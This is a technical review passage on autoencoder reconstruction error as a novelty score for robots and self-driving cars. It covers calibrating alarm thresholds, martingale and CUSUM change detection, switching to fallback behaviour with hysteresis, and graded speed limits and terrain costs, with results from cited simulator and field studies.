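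In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested SelfOracle again in the same simulator, on 265 failures. With the 1% setting, it predicted 79% of them on average, and 60% of its alarms were correct. In severe weather it predicted 95%. In milder weather it predicted 84%, but only 44% of its alarms preceded a failure. When the weather was fine and the driving network itself was faulty, it predicted 57%, which makes sense because SelfOracle monitors only the camera image. The average share of failures predicted fell from 94% one second before the failure to 64% at three seconds, a much larger effect of lead time than in the original study.

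In a test on a physical car, the VAE missed about 90% of the runs in which the car left the road. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded a LeoRover, a small four-wheeled robot, as it followed a taped road at up to 0.4 metres a second, then scored the recordings. The VAE raised no false alarms in 65 normal laps. But when distorted camera images made the rover leave the road, the VAE detected only 9% of the runs on one circuit and 10% on the other. It also detected only 10% of the departures caused by a real change in the room, such as an obstacle or a covered line. On simulator recordings, with the same threshold rule, it detected every departure caused by weather or darkness but raised false alarms in 17% of the normal recordings.

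A lower threshold would not have made the detector work in the physical tests. For the distorted images, the AUROC was 0.256 on one circuit and 0.522 on the other, so the runs that ended off the road usually scored lower than normal laps on the first circuit and about the same on the second.

### From frames to hours

A camera at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If 1% of familiar frames exceed the threshold, the robot flags 360 frames an hour. The flagged frames come in clusters because successive frames are alike. For example, a shadow that takes two seconds to pass can account for 20 of them. If every cluster were that long, the robot would raise 18 separate false alarms an hour, or about one every three minutes.

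SelfOracle's false-alarm rates apply to three-second windows, and an hour contains 1,200 of them. Its 4.6% rate therefore means about 55 false alarms an hour in normal driving, and its 0.2% rate means two or three. The first rate would be far too high for a delivery robot that stops at each alarm.

At ten frames per second, flagging only one familiar frame in an eight-hour shift requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 288,000. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 287,999 calibration scores, and eight hours of continuous driving isn't enough to provide them because neighbouring frames add so little information. Designers therefore usually combine evidence from several frames, which delays the alarm.

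### Smoothing and counting

SelfOracle averages the last *k* errors. Suppose the usual error is 0.038, the threshold is 0.065, and a sudden change raises the error to 0.10. With *k* = 10, the average crosses the threshold at the fifth new frame, half a second after the change. If the error rises only to 0.07, the average takes nine frames to cross. Smoothing thus delays the alarm most when the novelty raises the error only slightly above the threshold. Giving recent frames more weight, as Ayerdi and colleagues did, shortens the delay but lets more spikes in the error trigger the alarm.

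Averaged scores vary less than single-frame scores, so a threshold fitted to single-frame scores is too high for them, and the rates of both alarms and detections fall below the intended ones. The calibration scores should go through the same filter as the live ones.

A *k*-of-*n* rule raises an alarm only when at least *k* of the last *n* frames exceed the threshold. With a three-of-five rule at 10 frames a second, the alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first flagged frame. If frames were independent, this rule would reduce 360 flagged frames an hour to about one alarm every three hours. But consecutive frames are correlated, so the rule removes isolated glitches, such as a corrupted frame, while longer disturbances, such as a two-second shadow, still cause alarms.

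*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for a simulated car that fits a trend to the latest VAE errors and extends it a few steps into the future. The monitor raises an alarm if at least the last *q* predicted values exceed the threshold, so it can give a warning before the actual error does. The trend becomes less reliable the further ahead the monitor predicts, and a larger *q* compensates by requiring the predicted errors to stay above the threshold for more steps.

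### Martingale tests

A test repeated on every frame has many chances to be wrong. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) notes that standard tests for distribution shift work on a fixed batch of data, and that they can lose their guarantee or become inefficient when applied to a live stream. A martingale test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the p-values will be small. One betting rule multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(2√p) at each step. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the data are familiar, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. This makes the game fair, and the gambler's money is then called a martingale. In a fair game without debt, the chance of ever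 reaching 100 times the starting money is at most 1 in 100. An alarm set at 100 coins therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding on familiar data, however long the robot runs. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a threshold of 1/α keeps the false alarm probability at or below α.

Three frames in a row with p = 0.01 take the gambler from 1 coin to 125, so the alarm can come quickly at the start. The gambler usually loses money while the data are familiar, though, and after 100 familiar frames typically has only a few billionths of a coin left. Raising the alarm then takes about 15 frames in a row with p = 0.01. Practical detectors avoid this delay by restarting the bet or using only recent frames, but the false-alarm limit for the whole run then no longer applies.

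Ranking each new score against all the scores seen so far also delays the alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how scores from after a change enter the reference pool, which makes later scores look ordinary and weakens the evidence of a change.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a martingale from whole episodes of robot operation. A network receives one old and one new sample in random order and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. Each correct prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 episodes. The test gave warning before failures in a simulated aircraft taxiing task and on a physical free-flying robot. Luo and colleagues designed it for gradual changes, such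 as a degrading sensor, and say it isn't meant to trigger a safety response to a sudden event.

### Conformal alarms on cars and robot arms

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) combined a VAE, conformal p-values and a martingale in a simulated emergency braking system. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a controller braked from an initial speed between 90 and 100 km/h. The training images covered rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. Another 2,040 images from separate simulations formed the calibration set.

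For every camera frame, the VAE draws several codes and rebuilds the image from each. Each rebuilt image gives a squared error and hence a p-value (without the added 1), and the detector combines the p-values into a martingale *M* for that frame. It then keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit τ. The allowance δ drains the total during familiar driving, and the zero stops the total from running into debt. Statisticians call this procedure a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

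In the 108 familiar episodes, the detector raised between zero and two false alarms, depending on the settings. It detected all 92 episodes in which the rain rose above 20. The average delay was 18 to 20 frames, or nearly a second at 20 frames a second. A car at 97 km/h covers about 27 metres in a second, more than a quarter of the distance it had for braking. Computing time also limited the number of draws, since ten took 37 milliseconds but twenty took 75, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

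These results are good, but the conformal theory doesn't guarantee them. All the draws for a frame come from the same image, so one odd but harmless object makes all their p-values small. In one familiar episode, a speed limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly raised the total. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. In a second simulated test, with lines painted on the road to mislead a driving network, the detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes. The car crashed in 69 of them, so the other 36 alarms correctly detected novelty but were false as crash predictions.

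Newer robot work usually calibrates on whole runs. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used recordings of physical two-armed robots handling cables and a simulated pushing task. The scores they calibrated included an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They smoothed each score over 50 samples, kept only the highest value from each run, and set the threshold from the highest values of held-back normal runs. Because each run supplies only one value, the dependence between time steps within a run doesn't matter as long as the runs are exchangeable.

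The resulting limit is easier to interpret than a rate per frame. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, it limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. With a 10% limit and one-minute runs, an arm working continuously would have at most six false alarms an hour on average. However, setting the threshold on the highest score makes the detector less sensitive, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative. If scores always peak when a gripper touches an object, the threshold must be above that peak, so a smaller but abnormal rise during free movement doesn't trigger an alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* instead varies the threshold during the task.

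### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits alarms on new data that are exchangeable with the calibration data, but it doesn't limit how many novel scenes the robot misses. If a robot used a random number as its novelty score, a conformal threshold could still hold false alarms on familiar data to 1%, but the robot would also flag only 1% of novel scenes. Ward and colleagues included random scores among their comparisons for a similar reason. How often a real score rises in novel scenes depends on the autoencoder and the scenes, and only tests on unfamiliar data can measure it.

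The guarantee also does not limit needless alarms in new but safe conditions. If the lighting changes, for example, the data are no longer exchangeable, so the alarm rate can take any value.

Even the limit on false alarms can fail in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration runs' highest scores, so about nine in ten successful runs should have passed without an alarm. With one detector on real robots, only 40% of successful runs did. One possible cause is that the test runs differed from the calibration runs in a way that was harmless to the task but raised the detector's scores.

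### Different sites, seasons and cameras

Small changes in the usual score have large effects on the alarm rate, because the threshold lies in the thin tail of the distribution. For the gamma curve with α = 15 and β = 392, the 1% threshold is 0.065. If a new site has rougher textures that make every error 30% larger, the share of flagged frames rises from 1% to about 12%. If a slightly blurred lens makes every error 20% smaller, the share falls to about 0.03%. The blurred lens is more dangerous, because the robot seems to be working perfectly while novel scenes need a larger rise in error to trigger an alarm.

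*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists many causes of such shifts, including blurred cameras, sensor mounts that loosen and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. Moving from a simulator to a real robot is another. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical model car with a detailed simulation of it. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but the driving network's uncertainty scores differed. Those aren't autoencoder scores, but the result is a reason to distrust any threshold set only in simulation.

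A threshold set on pooled calibration data from every site can still give very different false alarm rates at each one. If a company operates robots equally at ten sites, an overall false alarm rate of 1% could mean 10% at one site and none at the other nine. Separate thresholds for each site, season and camera avoid this, but each needs its own calibration data, and a company that starts in summer won't have winter data yet.

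The remaining option is to recalibrate during operation. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026), which isn't specific to robots, warns that a detector can raise false alarms persistently after operating conditions change. It recommends detecting the change, suspending anomaly decisions, retraining on the new normal data and then resuming. A robot that follows this procedure has no novelty alarm when its surroundings are least familiar, so it needs another way to stay cautious during retraining. Someone also has to check that the new data are normal, because recalibrating the threshold while a sensor is slowly failing will make the detector treat the failure as normal.

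## How does a robot switch to a safer behaviour when a scene is novel?

A robot can judge risk in two ways, one learned and one simple and cautious, and switch to the cautious one when the novelty score is high. Richter and Roy built such a system for a model race car that had to reach a goal quickly without a map. The system also trained on data from the cautious driving, so the car needed less caution on later visits.

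The car used two neural networks. A collision predictor estimated from a camera image how likely a planned motion was to end in a crash, and an autoencoder trained on the same images as the predictor detected novelty. The car treated an image as novel if the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded the 99th-percentile threshold. It used the collision predictor for familiar images and switched to a prior for novel ones. The prior was an estimate of risk that engineers fixed in advance and that needed no training data.

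The car drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of environment, but lost this speed advantage in novel ones. It slowed down for any kind of novelty, whereas McAllister and colleagues argue that a robot should ignore a new corridor color but not a new obstacle.

### From collision probability to speed

The method for choosing a speed comes from *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015), in which the car used lidar instead of a camera. Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, presents the camera version as an adaptation of the same collision predictions.

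The lidar car has a library of ready-made maneuvers, each two metres long, at many speeds and steering angles. It discards those that would hit a visible obstacle, computes a cost for each of the others, and starts on the cheapest:

cost(a) = J_a(a) + h(a) + J_c · f_c(a)

Here J_a is the time the maneuver *a* takes, and *h* estimates the remaining time to the goal if the car keeps its speed. J_c is the penalty for a collision, and f_c is the probability that the maneuver will leave the car in a state where no braking or steering can prevent a crash. The car replans as new sensor data arrive.

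No rule in this formula tells the car to slow down. It slows down when the risk of going fast outweighs the time saved. Suppose the goal is ten metres beyond the end of the maneuver, and a crash costs as much as 20 seconds of travel. At 4 metres per second the whole trip takes 3 seconds, and at 2 metres per second it takes 6. The choice then depends on where the collision probabilities come from:

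| Source of the estimate | Collision probability (fast, slow) | Cost at 4 m/s | Cost at 2 m/s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, familiar hallway | 2%, 1% | 3.4 | 6.2 | Fast |
| Prior, unfamiliar place | 50%, 0% | 13 | 6 | Slow |
| No data and no prior | 50%, 50% | 13 | 16 | Fast |

The prior uses a braking calculation to set the collision probability at zero if the car can stop within the free space it has observed, and above zero otherwise. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop from 2 metres per second and two metres to stop from 4 metres per second. With one metre of visible floor beyond the maneuver, only the slower speed gets a collision probability of zero.

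The last row of the table shows why a prior is necessary. A planner with no information about risk assigns every maneuver the same risk, so it chooses the fastest one. Richter and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation by testing a planner trained only on hallways on 25 random maps that joined hallways to a forest. The car reached the goal in all 25 runs with the prior, but without it the car accelerated to full speed among the trees and only 12% of runs succeeded.

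The prior also makes the car cautious only if the crash penalty is large enough. If the penalty in the example were only 2 seconds, the prior's row would show 4 for driving fast and 6 for the slower option, so the car would drive fast into the unfamiliar scene. In the simulated hallways, every run crashed when the penalty was very low, whether the planner used data, the prior or both.

Richter and colleagues measured novelty on the lidar car without a separate detector. They described each situation with four hand-designed numbers, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed at the end of the maneuver, and counted the training examples close to it. The prior had the same weight as five examples. In a familiar hallway, the car had about 100 nearby examples, so the data carried about 95% of the weight. When a physical car drove in a large MIT building, the count fell to zero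 in open areas that looked nothing like the training hallways, and the car relied entirely on the prior.

Counting neighbours works when the input is only four numbers. With thousands of pixels, even two images of the same corridor can be far apart, so the count would be close to zero almost everywhere. An autoencoder can test familiarity on images, which, according to Richter, contain useful information well beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. However, the car loses the smooth blend between data and prior, because a threshold makes the change all at once. A designer can also let the speed limit fall gradually as the score rises.

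### Learning from the cautious drives

While the car drives cautiously through a new kind of place, it records images, then labels them itself and retrains on them. Similar scenes then score as familiar, and the car can drive through them faster. Richter reports that the system can start with no training. At first every scene is novel, so the prior determines all the driving, and the set of familiar environments grows from there.

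Each label records whether a maneuver from a given position would have made a crash unavoidable. For the lidar car, Richter and colleagues produced the labels in a simulator, so the car did not have to crash. They placed the car at a random position on a known map, simulated what the lidar would detect from there, and picked one maneuver at random. A search program then looked for three more maneuvers, or six metres of driving, that avoided every obstacle on the full map, including those hidden from the lidar. If it found none, the label was "collision".

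After driving slowly down a real corridor, a robot could apply the same test. By then it has mapped what was behind the corner, so it can label the images it took before the corner with what it found there.

Testing maneuvers that the robot never performed matters because cautious driving contains no fast turns. If the robot retrained only on its own slow motions, the autoencoder would rebuild images of the corridor well and raise no alarm, because it checks only the image, but the predictor would have no examples of taking a corner there at speed. The lidar car's neighbour count included the speed, so a fast maneuver in a place known only from slow driving would still have had few neighbours.

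Wrong labels are a worse problem. If the robot's range sensor misses a glass wall, the map shows free space behind it, and the labels mark maneuvers through the glass as safe. Retraining on these labels makes the predictor repeat the error and removes the novelty alarm that had kept the robot slow near the glass. The labels need an independent check, such as a bumper or a person reviewing samples, before retraining.

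### Why both networks need the same training data

The robot must detect when its collision predictor wasn't trained on scenes like the present one. The autoencoder's reconstruction error reliably indicates this only if both networks were trained on the same scenes. If the predictor was trained only on hallways, but the autoencoder was trained on hallways and parking garages, the reconstruction error in a garage will be low and the robot will drive at full speed, relying on a predictor that was never trained on garages. The opposite mismatch is much less harmful. If the predictor was trained on garages and the autoencoder wasn't, the robot will drive through them more slowly than it needs to.

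A team can easily create this dangerous mismatch by accident, because a predictor needs labels and an autoencoder doesn't. If only ten of a team's 100 hours of video are labelled, it might well train the autoencoder on all 100 to reduce false alarms. The robot would then raise fewer alarms, but partly because the autoencoder would no longer flag some scenes that are missing from the predictor's training data.

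The same reasoning determines the order of retraining. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* describes a design that trains the perception network on new data first, and the autoencoder only after that network has finished. If the autoencoder were trained first, the new scenes would stop raising an alarm before the perception network had learned them.

Training the autoencoder on the same data as the other network is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will flag what the other network never learned. Richter and Roy had also tried their detector on handwritten digits, with letters as the novel images. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* reports a repeat of that test, in which the autoencoder passed all 100 digits as familiar and flagged all 100 letters. The researchers then trained it again without the digits 2, 3 and 5, and it passed 83 of 100 images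 of those digits as familiar. A classifier that had learned only the other seven digits, and always chose one of them, would have been wrong about all 83.

They reduced the misses to 8 in 100 with a deeper network whose code had only seven numbers, but it also flagged 8 of 100 familiar digits as novel. They chose that design after trying several on this same task, so the figure is probably optimistic. Comparing a classifier's answers for the original and the rebuilt image eliminated the misses but raised the false alarms to 20 in 100. They consider false alarms the less serious error, which is reasonable for safety, but a robot with that rate would spend about a fifth of its time on familiar ground in fallback mode and lose much of the speed that justified the learned predictor.

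### Monitor, decision rule, fallback and return

A switching system needs a monitor that computes the score, a rule that decides when to switch, a fallback behavior, and a rule for returning to normal behavior. The first three appear in the "dependability cage", a general safety design for automated vehicles that *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* builds on. One monitor checks whether the current situation resembles those known from development. A second checks the vehicle's actions against a set that engineers have defined as safe, which can catch errors in familiar situations. If either monitor raises an alarm, the system brings the vehicle into a state of acceptable risk, for example by continuing with reduced functions. The system also records the data for its developers. Engineers have evaluated the second monitor on an industrial prototype of a highway pilot, using data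 from German highways. The novelty monitor had been evaluated only in the digit tests.

The simplest fallback is to stop. In *GONet*, Hirose, Sadeghian and colleagues (2018) built a visual emergency stop for a physical indoor robot. Their system uses a generative network, trained mostly on images of places the robot can drive through, to rebuild the current image as such a place would look. It then compares the two images. A final layer, trained with a small set of labelled images of blocked or unsafe places, learns which differences mean that the robot can't proceed. GONet is therefore closer to a danger detector than Richter and Roy's autoencoder is, because a wall straight ahead should stop the robot however many walls it has seen. However, someone has to collect the unsafe examples, and the choice of examples affects which hazards the robot stops for.

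*DeepGuard* uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to predict failures and activate predefined safety guards in a simulated self-driving car. The guards prevented up to 89% of the predicted failures. The simulation is more informative than a test on recordings because the guards changed what the car did. But the percentage excludes failures that the system didn't predict, which the guards couldn't prevent.

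### Switching back without chattering

If the robot resumes normal driving whenever the score falls below the threshold, fluctuations in the score can make it switch rapidly between modes, which engineers call chattering. For example, with a threshold of 0.065 and ten frames per second, six successive scores of 0.063, 0.067, 0.064, 0.066, 0.062 and 0.068 make the robot change mode five times in half a second.

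Chattering, or rapid switching between controllers, can be unsafe even when each controller is safe on its own. If the learned controller would pass a pillar on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, a robot that alternates between them may drive straight into the pillar. Constant braking and accelerating also wear out the motors and make the robot's motion hard for bystanders to predict.

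The standard remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. If the robot enters the fallback when the score rises above 0.065 and leaves only when it drops below 0.056, it switches once in the example, at the second frame, and stays cautious. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual fluctuation of the score. However, a wider gap keeps the robot slow for longer after the novelty has passed. If the exit threshold is below the usual score for familiar scenes, the robot may never return to normal driving.

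Many designs require a minimum time in the fallback, or a run of low scores, before the robot returns to normal behaviour. These are poor tests for a stopped robot because its camera keeps recording the same view, so 50 low scores in a row may amount to a single piece of evidence. Requiring low scores over a few metres of travel is safer, but a stopped robot can't meet that requirement. It will also stay stopped if the view in front of it remains novel. It therefore needs another way to resume moving, such as a person's permission or a slow move under another sensor's control. A fallback that keeps the robot moving, like the braking-distance prior, can carry it out of the unfamiliar area without help.

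Hysteresis also does not prevent a slower cycle that the robot causes itself. Suppose fast driving blurs the images and the blur raises the novelty score. The robot slows down, the images sharpen, the score drops below even the lower threshold, and the robot speeds up again. Engineers can break the cycle by including fast, blurred images in the training data of both networks, or by limiting the speed for some distance after each return to normal driving.

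### Whether the fallback is safe in the new place

Switching helps only if the fallback works where the learned model doesn't, and the novelty score doesn't measure that. The braking-distance prior needs no training data, but it still makes assumptions. The 2015 planner assumes that the sensor is noiseless and that nothing on the map moves. A glass door violates the first assumption, and a running child violates the second. Designers are less likely to have anticipated such hazards in places where they never tested the robot.

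The fault that triggered the alarm can also affect the fallback. If mud covers the lens, the autoencoder may well flag the image, but a fallback that slows down and follows the corridor by camera has to steer by the same image. Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, proposes handing control to a default behavior that doesn't require knowing what the image contains. Braking in a straight line and driving slowly by lidar both meet that requirement. Separate sensors can still fail together, for example in thick smoke, which affects both cameras and lidar.

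Stopping is a reasonable default for a small wheeled robot indoors, but it creates a new danger on a railway crossing or in a fast traffic lane. A walking robot can fall if it freezes in mid-step. An airplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. A multirotor drone can hover, but it needs an estimate of its own position, which may come from the same camera whose images were flagged as novel. Richter and colleagues mention the usual alternative for aircraft, a circular holding pattern within airspace the sensors have already found to be clear.

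### Whether the robot can still reach it

A fallback is useless if the robot is going too fast to carry it out. The 2015 learned planner runs this risk because it gained speed by giving up the guarantee that the car could always stop. Approaching a blind corner, the baseline planner slowed from 4 metres per second to 1 so that it could stop within the floor it had observed. The learned planner took a similar turn at 6 metres per second, when every possible emergency stop would have ended in unseen space. In simulated hallways it drove about 80% faster than the baseline and never crashed at a suitable penalty, but it exceeded the safe stopping distance by 5.75 metres on average. On a physical car in a cluttered laboratory, it reached the goal in 11.5 seconds, against the baseline's 23.7.

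If something unfamiliar comes into view halfway through such a turn, switching to the prior makes the planner prefer maneuvers that allow a stop, but there may be none left. A car travelling at 6 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop. If it can see only two metres of clear floor, it will still be moving at about 4.5 metres per second after covering them.

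The 25 successful forest runs are encouraging, but they don't show that the car would always slow down in time. The forest averaged one tree per 20 square metres, so the car usually had some room to slow down after leaving the hallway. A hallway that ended in a staircase would be a harder test.

A planner can avoid the problem by checking, before each step, that a complete fallback plan exists from the point where the step would end. If one exists, the robot takes the step and repeats the check. If no step passes, or the monitor raises an alarm, the robot carries out the fallback plan from the previous check. The robot always has a fallback plan if it starts with a valid one and the plan's assumptions hold. The baseline planner applies this rule with an emergency stop as the fallback, which is why it was so slow at corners.

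Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) connected this kind of check to a monitor in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first, and plans again. Their controller normally uses a learned perception system, but it always keeps a fallback plan available that doesn't depend on it. The controller tolerates perception errors up to a set size, and a monitor with a conformal threshold is meant to raise an alarm when errors exceed that size. They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway.

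That arrangement is stricter than choosing a novelty threshold and a fallback separately, and harder to build. The designers must bound the perception errors and specify a fallback that works from every state the controller allows and doesn't rely on the learned system. An ordinary reconstruction error doesn't measure the size of a perception error, so it can't simply replace their monitor.

The check also has to include the time the alarm takes. A car travelling at 4 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 2 metres. If smoothing delays the alarm by half a second, the car travels 2 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs 4 metres of clear distance instead of 2.

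## Can caution rise by degrees with the score?

Caution can rise by degrees if a controller uses the size of the score, not just whether it exceeds a threshold. A higher score can lower a speed limit, increase the penalty on a plan or on crossing a patch of ground, or guide an emergency maneuver. These rules avoid an abrupt switch to a fallback. However, a switch only requires the score to fall on the correct side of one threshold, while a graded rule also assumes that a larger score calls for more caution, and the evidence for that is weak.

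### Speed limits

The simplest graded rule sets the robot's top speed from the reconstruction error *s*. Suppose engineers allow 2.0 metres per second when the error is 0.01 or less and 0.4 metres per second when it is 0.03 or more. Between those values the limit follows a straight line:

v_max(s) = 2.0 − 80 (s − 0.01)

An error of 0.02 gives a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from that speed in 0.36 metres, compared with 1 metre from full speed.

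Small fluctuations in the error do less harm with a graded limit than with a switch. A change of 0.001 in the error moves the speed limit by only 0.08 metres per second, while a switch set at 0.02 could change it by 1.6. The minimum of 0.4 metres per second also keeps the robot moving, so the camera gets new views. But at that speed the robot would still fall down a staircase it failed to detect, so another sensor has to be able to stop it.

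Blending speeds is safer than blending steering commands. Any speed between two safe speeds is usually safe, but averaging two safe steering commands, or switching rapidly between them, can send the robot straight into an obstacle. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) nevertheless reports good results from mixing a learned controller with a safe one in varying proportions. With the mixture, a physical remote-controlled car left the track 60% less often than with the learned controller alone, and drove faster. Reinforcement learning set the proportions, though, so the result supports gradual blending but doesn't show whether novelty scores could guide it.

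A robot can also slow down without an explicit speed limit if its planner penalises fast collisions more than slow ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) describes a penalty that depends on the robot's speed and a cautious estimate of collision probability. The estimate rises with both the mean and the standard deviation of the model's predictions, so the robot slows down when the model predicts a crash and also when its predictions are uncertain. Because a reconstruction error is not a probability of collision, as that model's output is, someone has to choose the 0.01, the 0.03 and the straight line between them.

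### Terrain costs

A single score for the whole image doesn't show which part of the ground is unfamiliar. A planner that has an error for each patch of ground can steer around the patches with the highest error. For example, it might count each metre of ground with error *e* as 1 + 100*e* metres. A metre with an error of 0.02 then counts as 3 metres, so the planner will accept a detour up to three times as long over familiar ground.

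Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*, built such a score for a Polaris RZR, a four-wheeled off-road vehicle. They trained a variational autoencoder on its camera images but counted only the errors on ground that the vehicle went on to cross. Their software took the wheels' positions over the next four seconds and projected them back into the current image, which at 30 km/h marked out a strip about 35 metres long. It used lidar to delete any part of the strip hidden behind a bush or boulder, since those pixels show the obstacle instead of the ground. The training loss for an image of width *w* and height *h* was

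L = (1/(w·h)) Σᵢ Σⱼ m[i,j] (x′[i,j] − x[i,j])²

where the mask *m* is 1 on the strip and 0 elsewhere. Nobody has to label terrain or drive into a boulder to collect an example of one.

They recorded 2,000 images at each of two sites, the Arroyo Seco in California and the Mojave Desert, and tested the autoencoder on other recorded images in which people had marked ground and vegetation. These are the results for the network that did best overall:

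| Trained on | Tested on | Ground rated low-risk | Vegetation rated high-risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mojave | Arroyo | 85.1% | 81.1% | 0.888 |
| Mojave | Mojave | 67.1% | 77.1% | 0.737 |
| Arroyo | Arroyo | 78.7% | 75.4% | 0.826 |
| Arroyo | Mojave | 59.9% | 56.6% | 0.596 |

Schmid and colleagues conclude that the method rates around 85% of the ground as low-risk, but this holds only for the Arroyo images. In the Mojave images, it rated a third of the ground as high-risk. Vegetation is also an imperfect sign of danger, because the vehicle can drive over many of the Mojave's small plants. No planner used the scores, so the study doesn't show whether they would improve driving. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that an autoencoder may reconstruct impassable ground well, which would lead the planner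 to treat it as easy to cross.

### Using the error as confidence

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, used reconstruction error less directly, on a physical four-legged robot, ANYmal C. Their system, Wild Visual Navigation, learns which ground is passable while a person drives the robot for a few minutes. It compares the robot's commanded velocity with its actual velocity. When mud or undergrowth makes the robot move slower than commanded, the system gives the ground under it a lower passability value τ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

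The system divides each image into about 100 segments and describes each one with 90 numbers from a vision network trained beforehand on other images. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the descriptions of segments the robot has walked on. The system then turns the error *L* for any segment into a confidence *c* that the segment resembles ground already crossed. If *L* is below the mean error μ for crossed ground, *c* is 1. Otherwise

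c = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2k²σ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors on crossed ground. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, without which *c* would exceed 1.) With *k* = 2, an error two standard deviations above the mean gives a confidence of 0.61, and an error four above gives 0.14. Because μ and σ come from the current data, the scale adjusts as the autoencoder learns.

A second network learns to predict passability *t* from the same descriptions, with the loss

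Σ_crossed (t − τ)² + Σ_uncrossed (1 − c) t²

The second sum pushes predictions toward zero on ground the robot hasn't crossed, but only to the extent that the ground looks unfamiliar. Another patch of the grass the robot walked on has a confidence near 1 and hardly affects the sum, so the network can rate it just as highly. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) states that the anomaly score measures confidence and does not by itself determine what is passable.

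In a wood, ANYmal C reached all eight goals the operator set after two minutes of human driving, including several deliberately placed behind trees. In a park, it learned to follow a footpath from less than two minutes of demonstration, then made three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 kilometres, with a person correcting its heading at some junctions. For the second run, Frey and colleagues raised *k* from 2 to 3 and doubled the permitted rate of false positives. The robot then left the path for muddy patches that looked similar, and a person had to intervene. With *k* = 3, an error four standard deviations above the mean still gives a confidence of 0.41. Because they changed both settings at once, the run doesn't show which one caused this, but it does show that the conversion from error to confidence affects where the robot goes.

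Mattamala and colleagues later drove a newer model, ANYmal D, from a laboratory out onto grass. The system rated windows and closed glass doors as impassable, while a map based on shape alone marked them as passable. A person steered throughout, so the drive tested only the ratings.

These field results are the best physical evidence for any of the graded methods, but it is hard to tell how much the autoencoder contributed. On recorded images from a grassland, Frey and colleagues found that the confidence alone classified 77.6% of pixels correctly, against 78.2% for the full system, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. So the autoencoder's error was informative there, and the second network added little. Demonstration by a human driver matters much more. In *Do You Know the Way?*, Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025) ran Wild Visual Navigation on five simulated tasks, ten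 times each. It succeeded in 10% to 40% of runs when it had to learn on the way, and in 80% to 100% after about five minutes of human driving. They also warn that such methods can rule out new ground that is safe.

### Penalties on predicted states

The next approach applies the score to situations that the robot has only predicted. A world model is a network that predicts what the robot's sensors would register after a given action, usually as a latent code. A planner can use it to compare many action sequences without carrying them out. But the planner may pick a sequence that looks excellent only because the world model is wrong about it.

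*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* adds reconstruction error to the cost of each sequence. The planner draws random action sequences, and the world model predicts the latent states *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on that each would produce. A VAE trained on the same images as the world model then tries to rebuild every predicted state. The total cost is

L = L_goal + w Σᵢ L_rec(zᵢ)

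where L_goal is the squared difference between the last predicted state and the goal, L_rec is the reconstruction error, and *w* is a weight. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats until the sequences settle.

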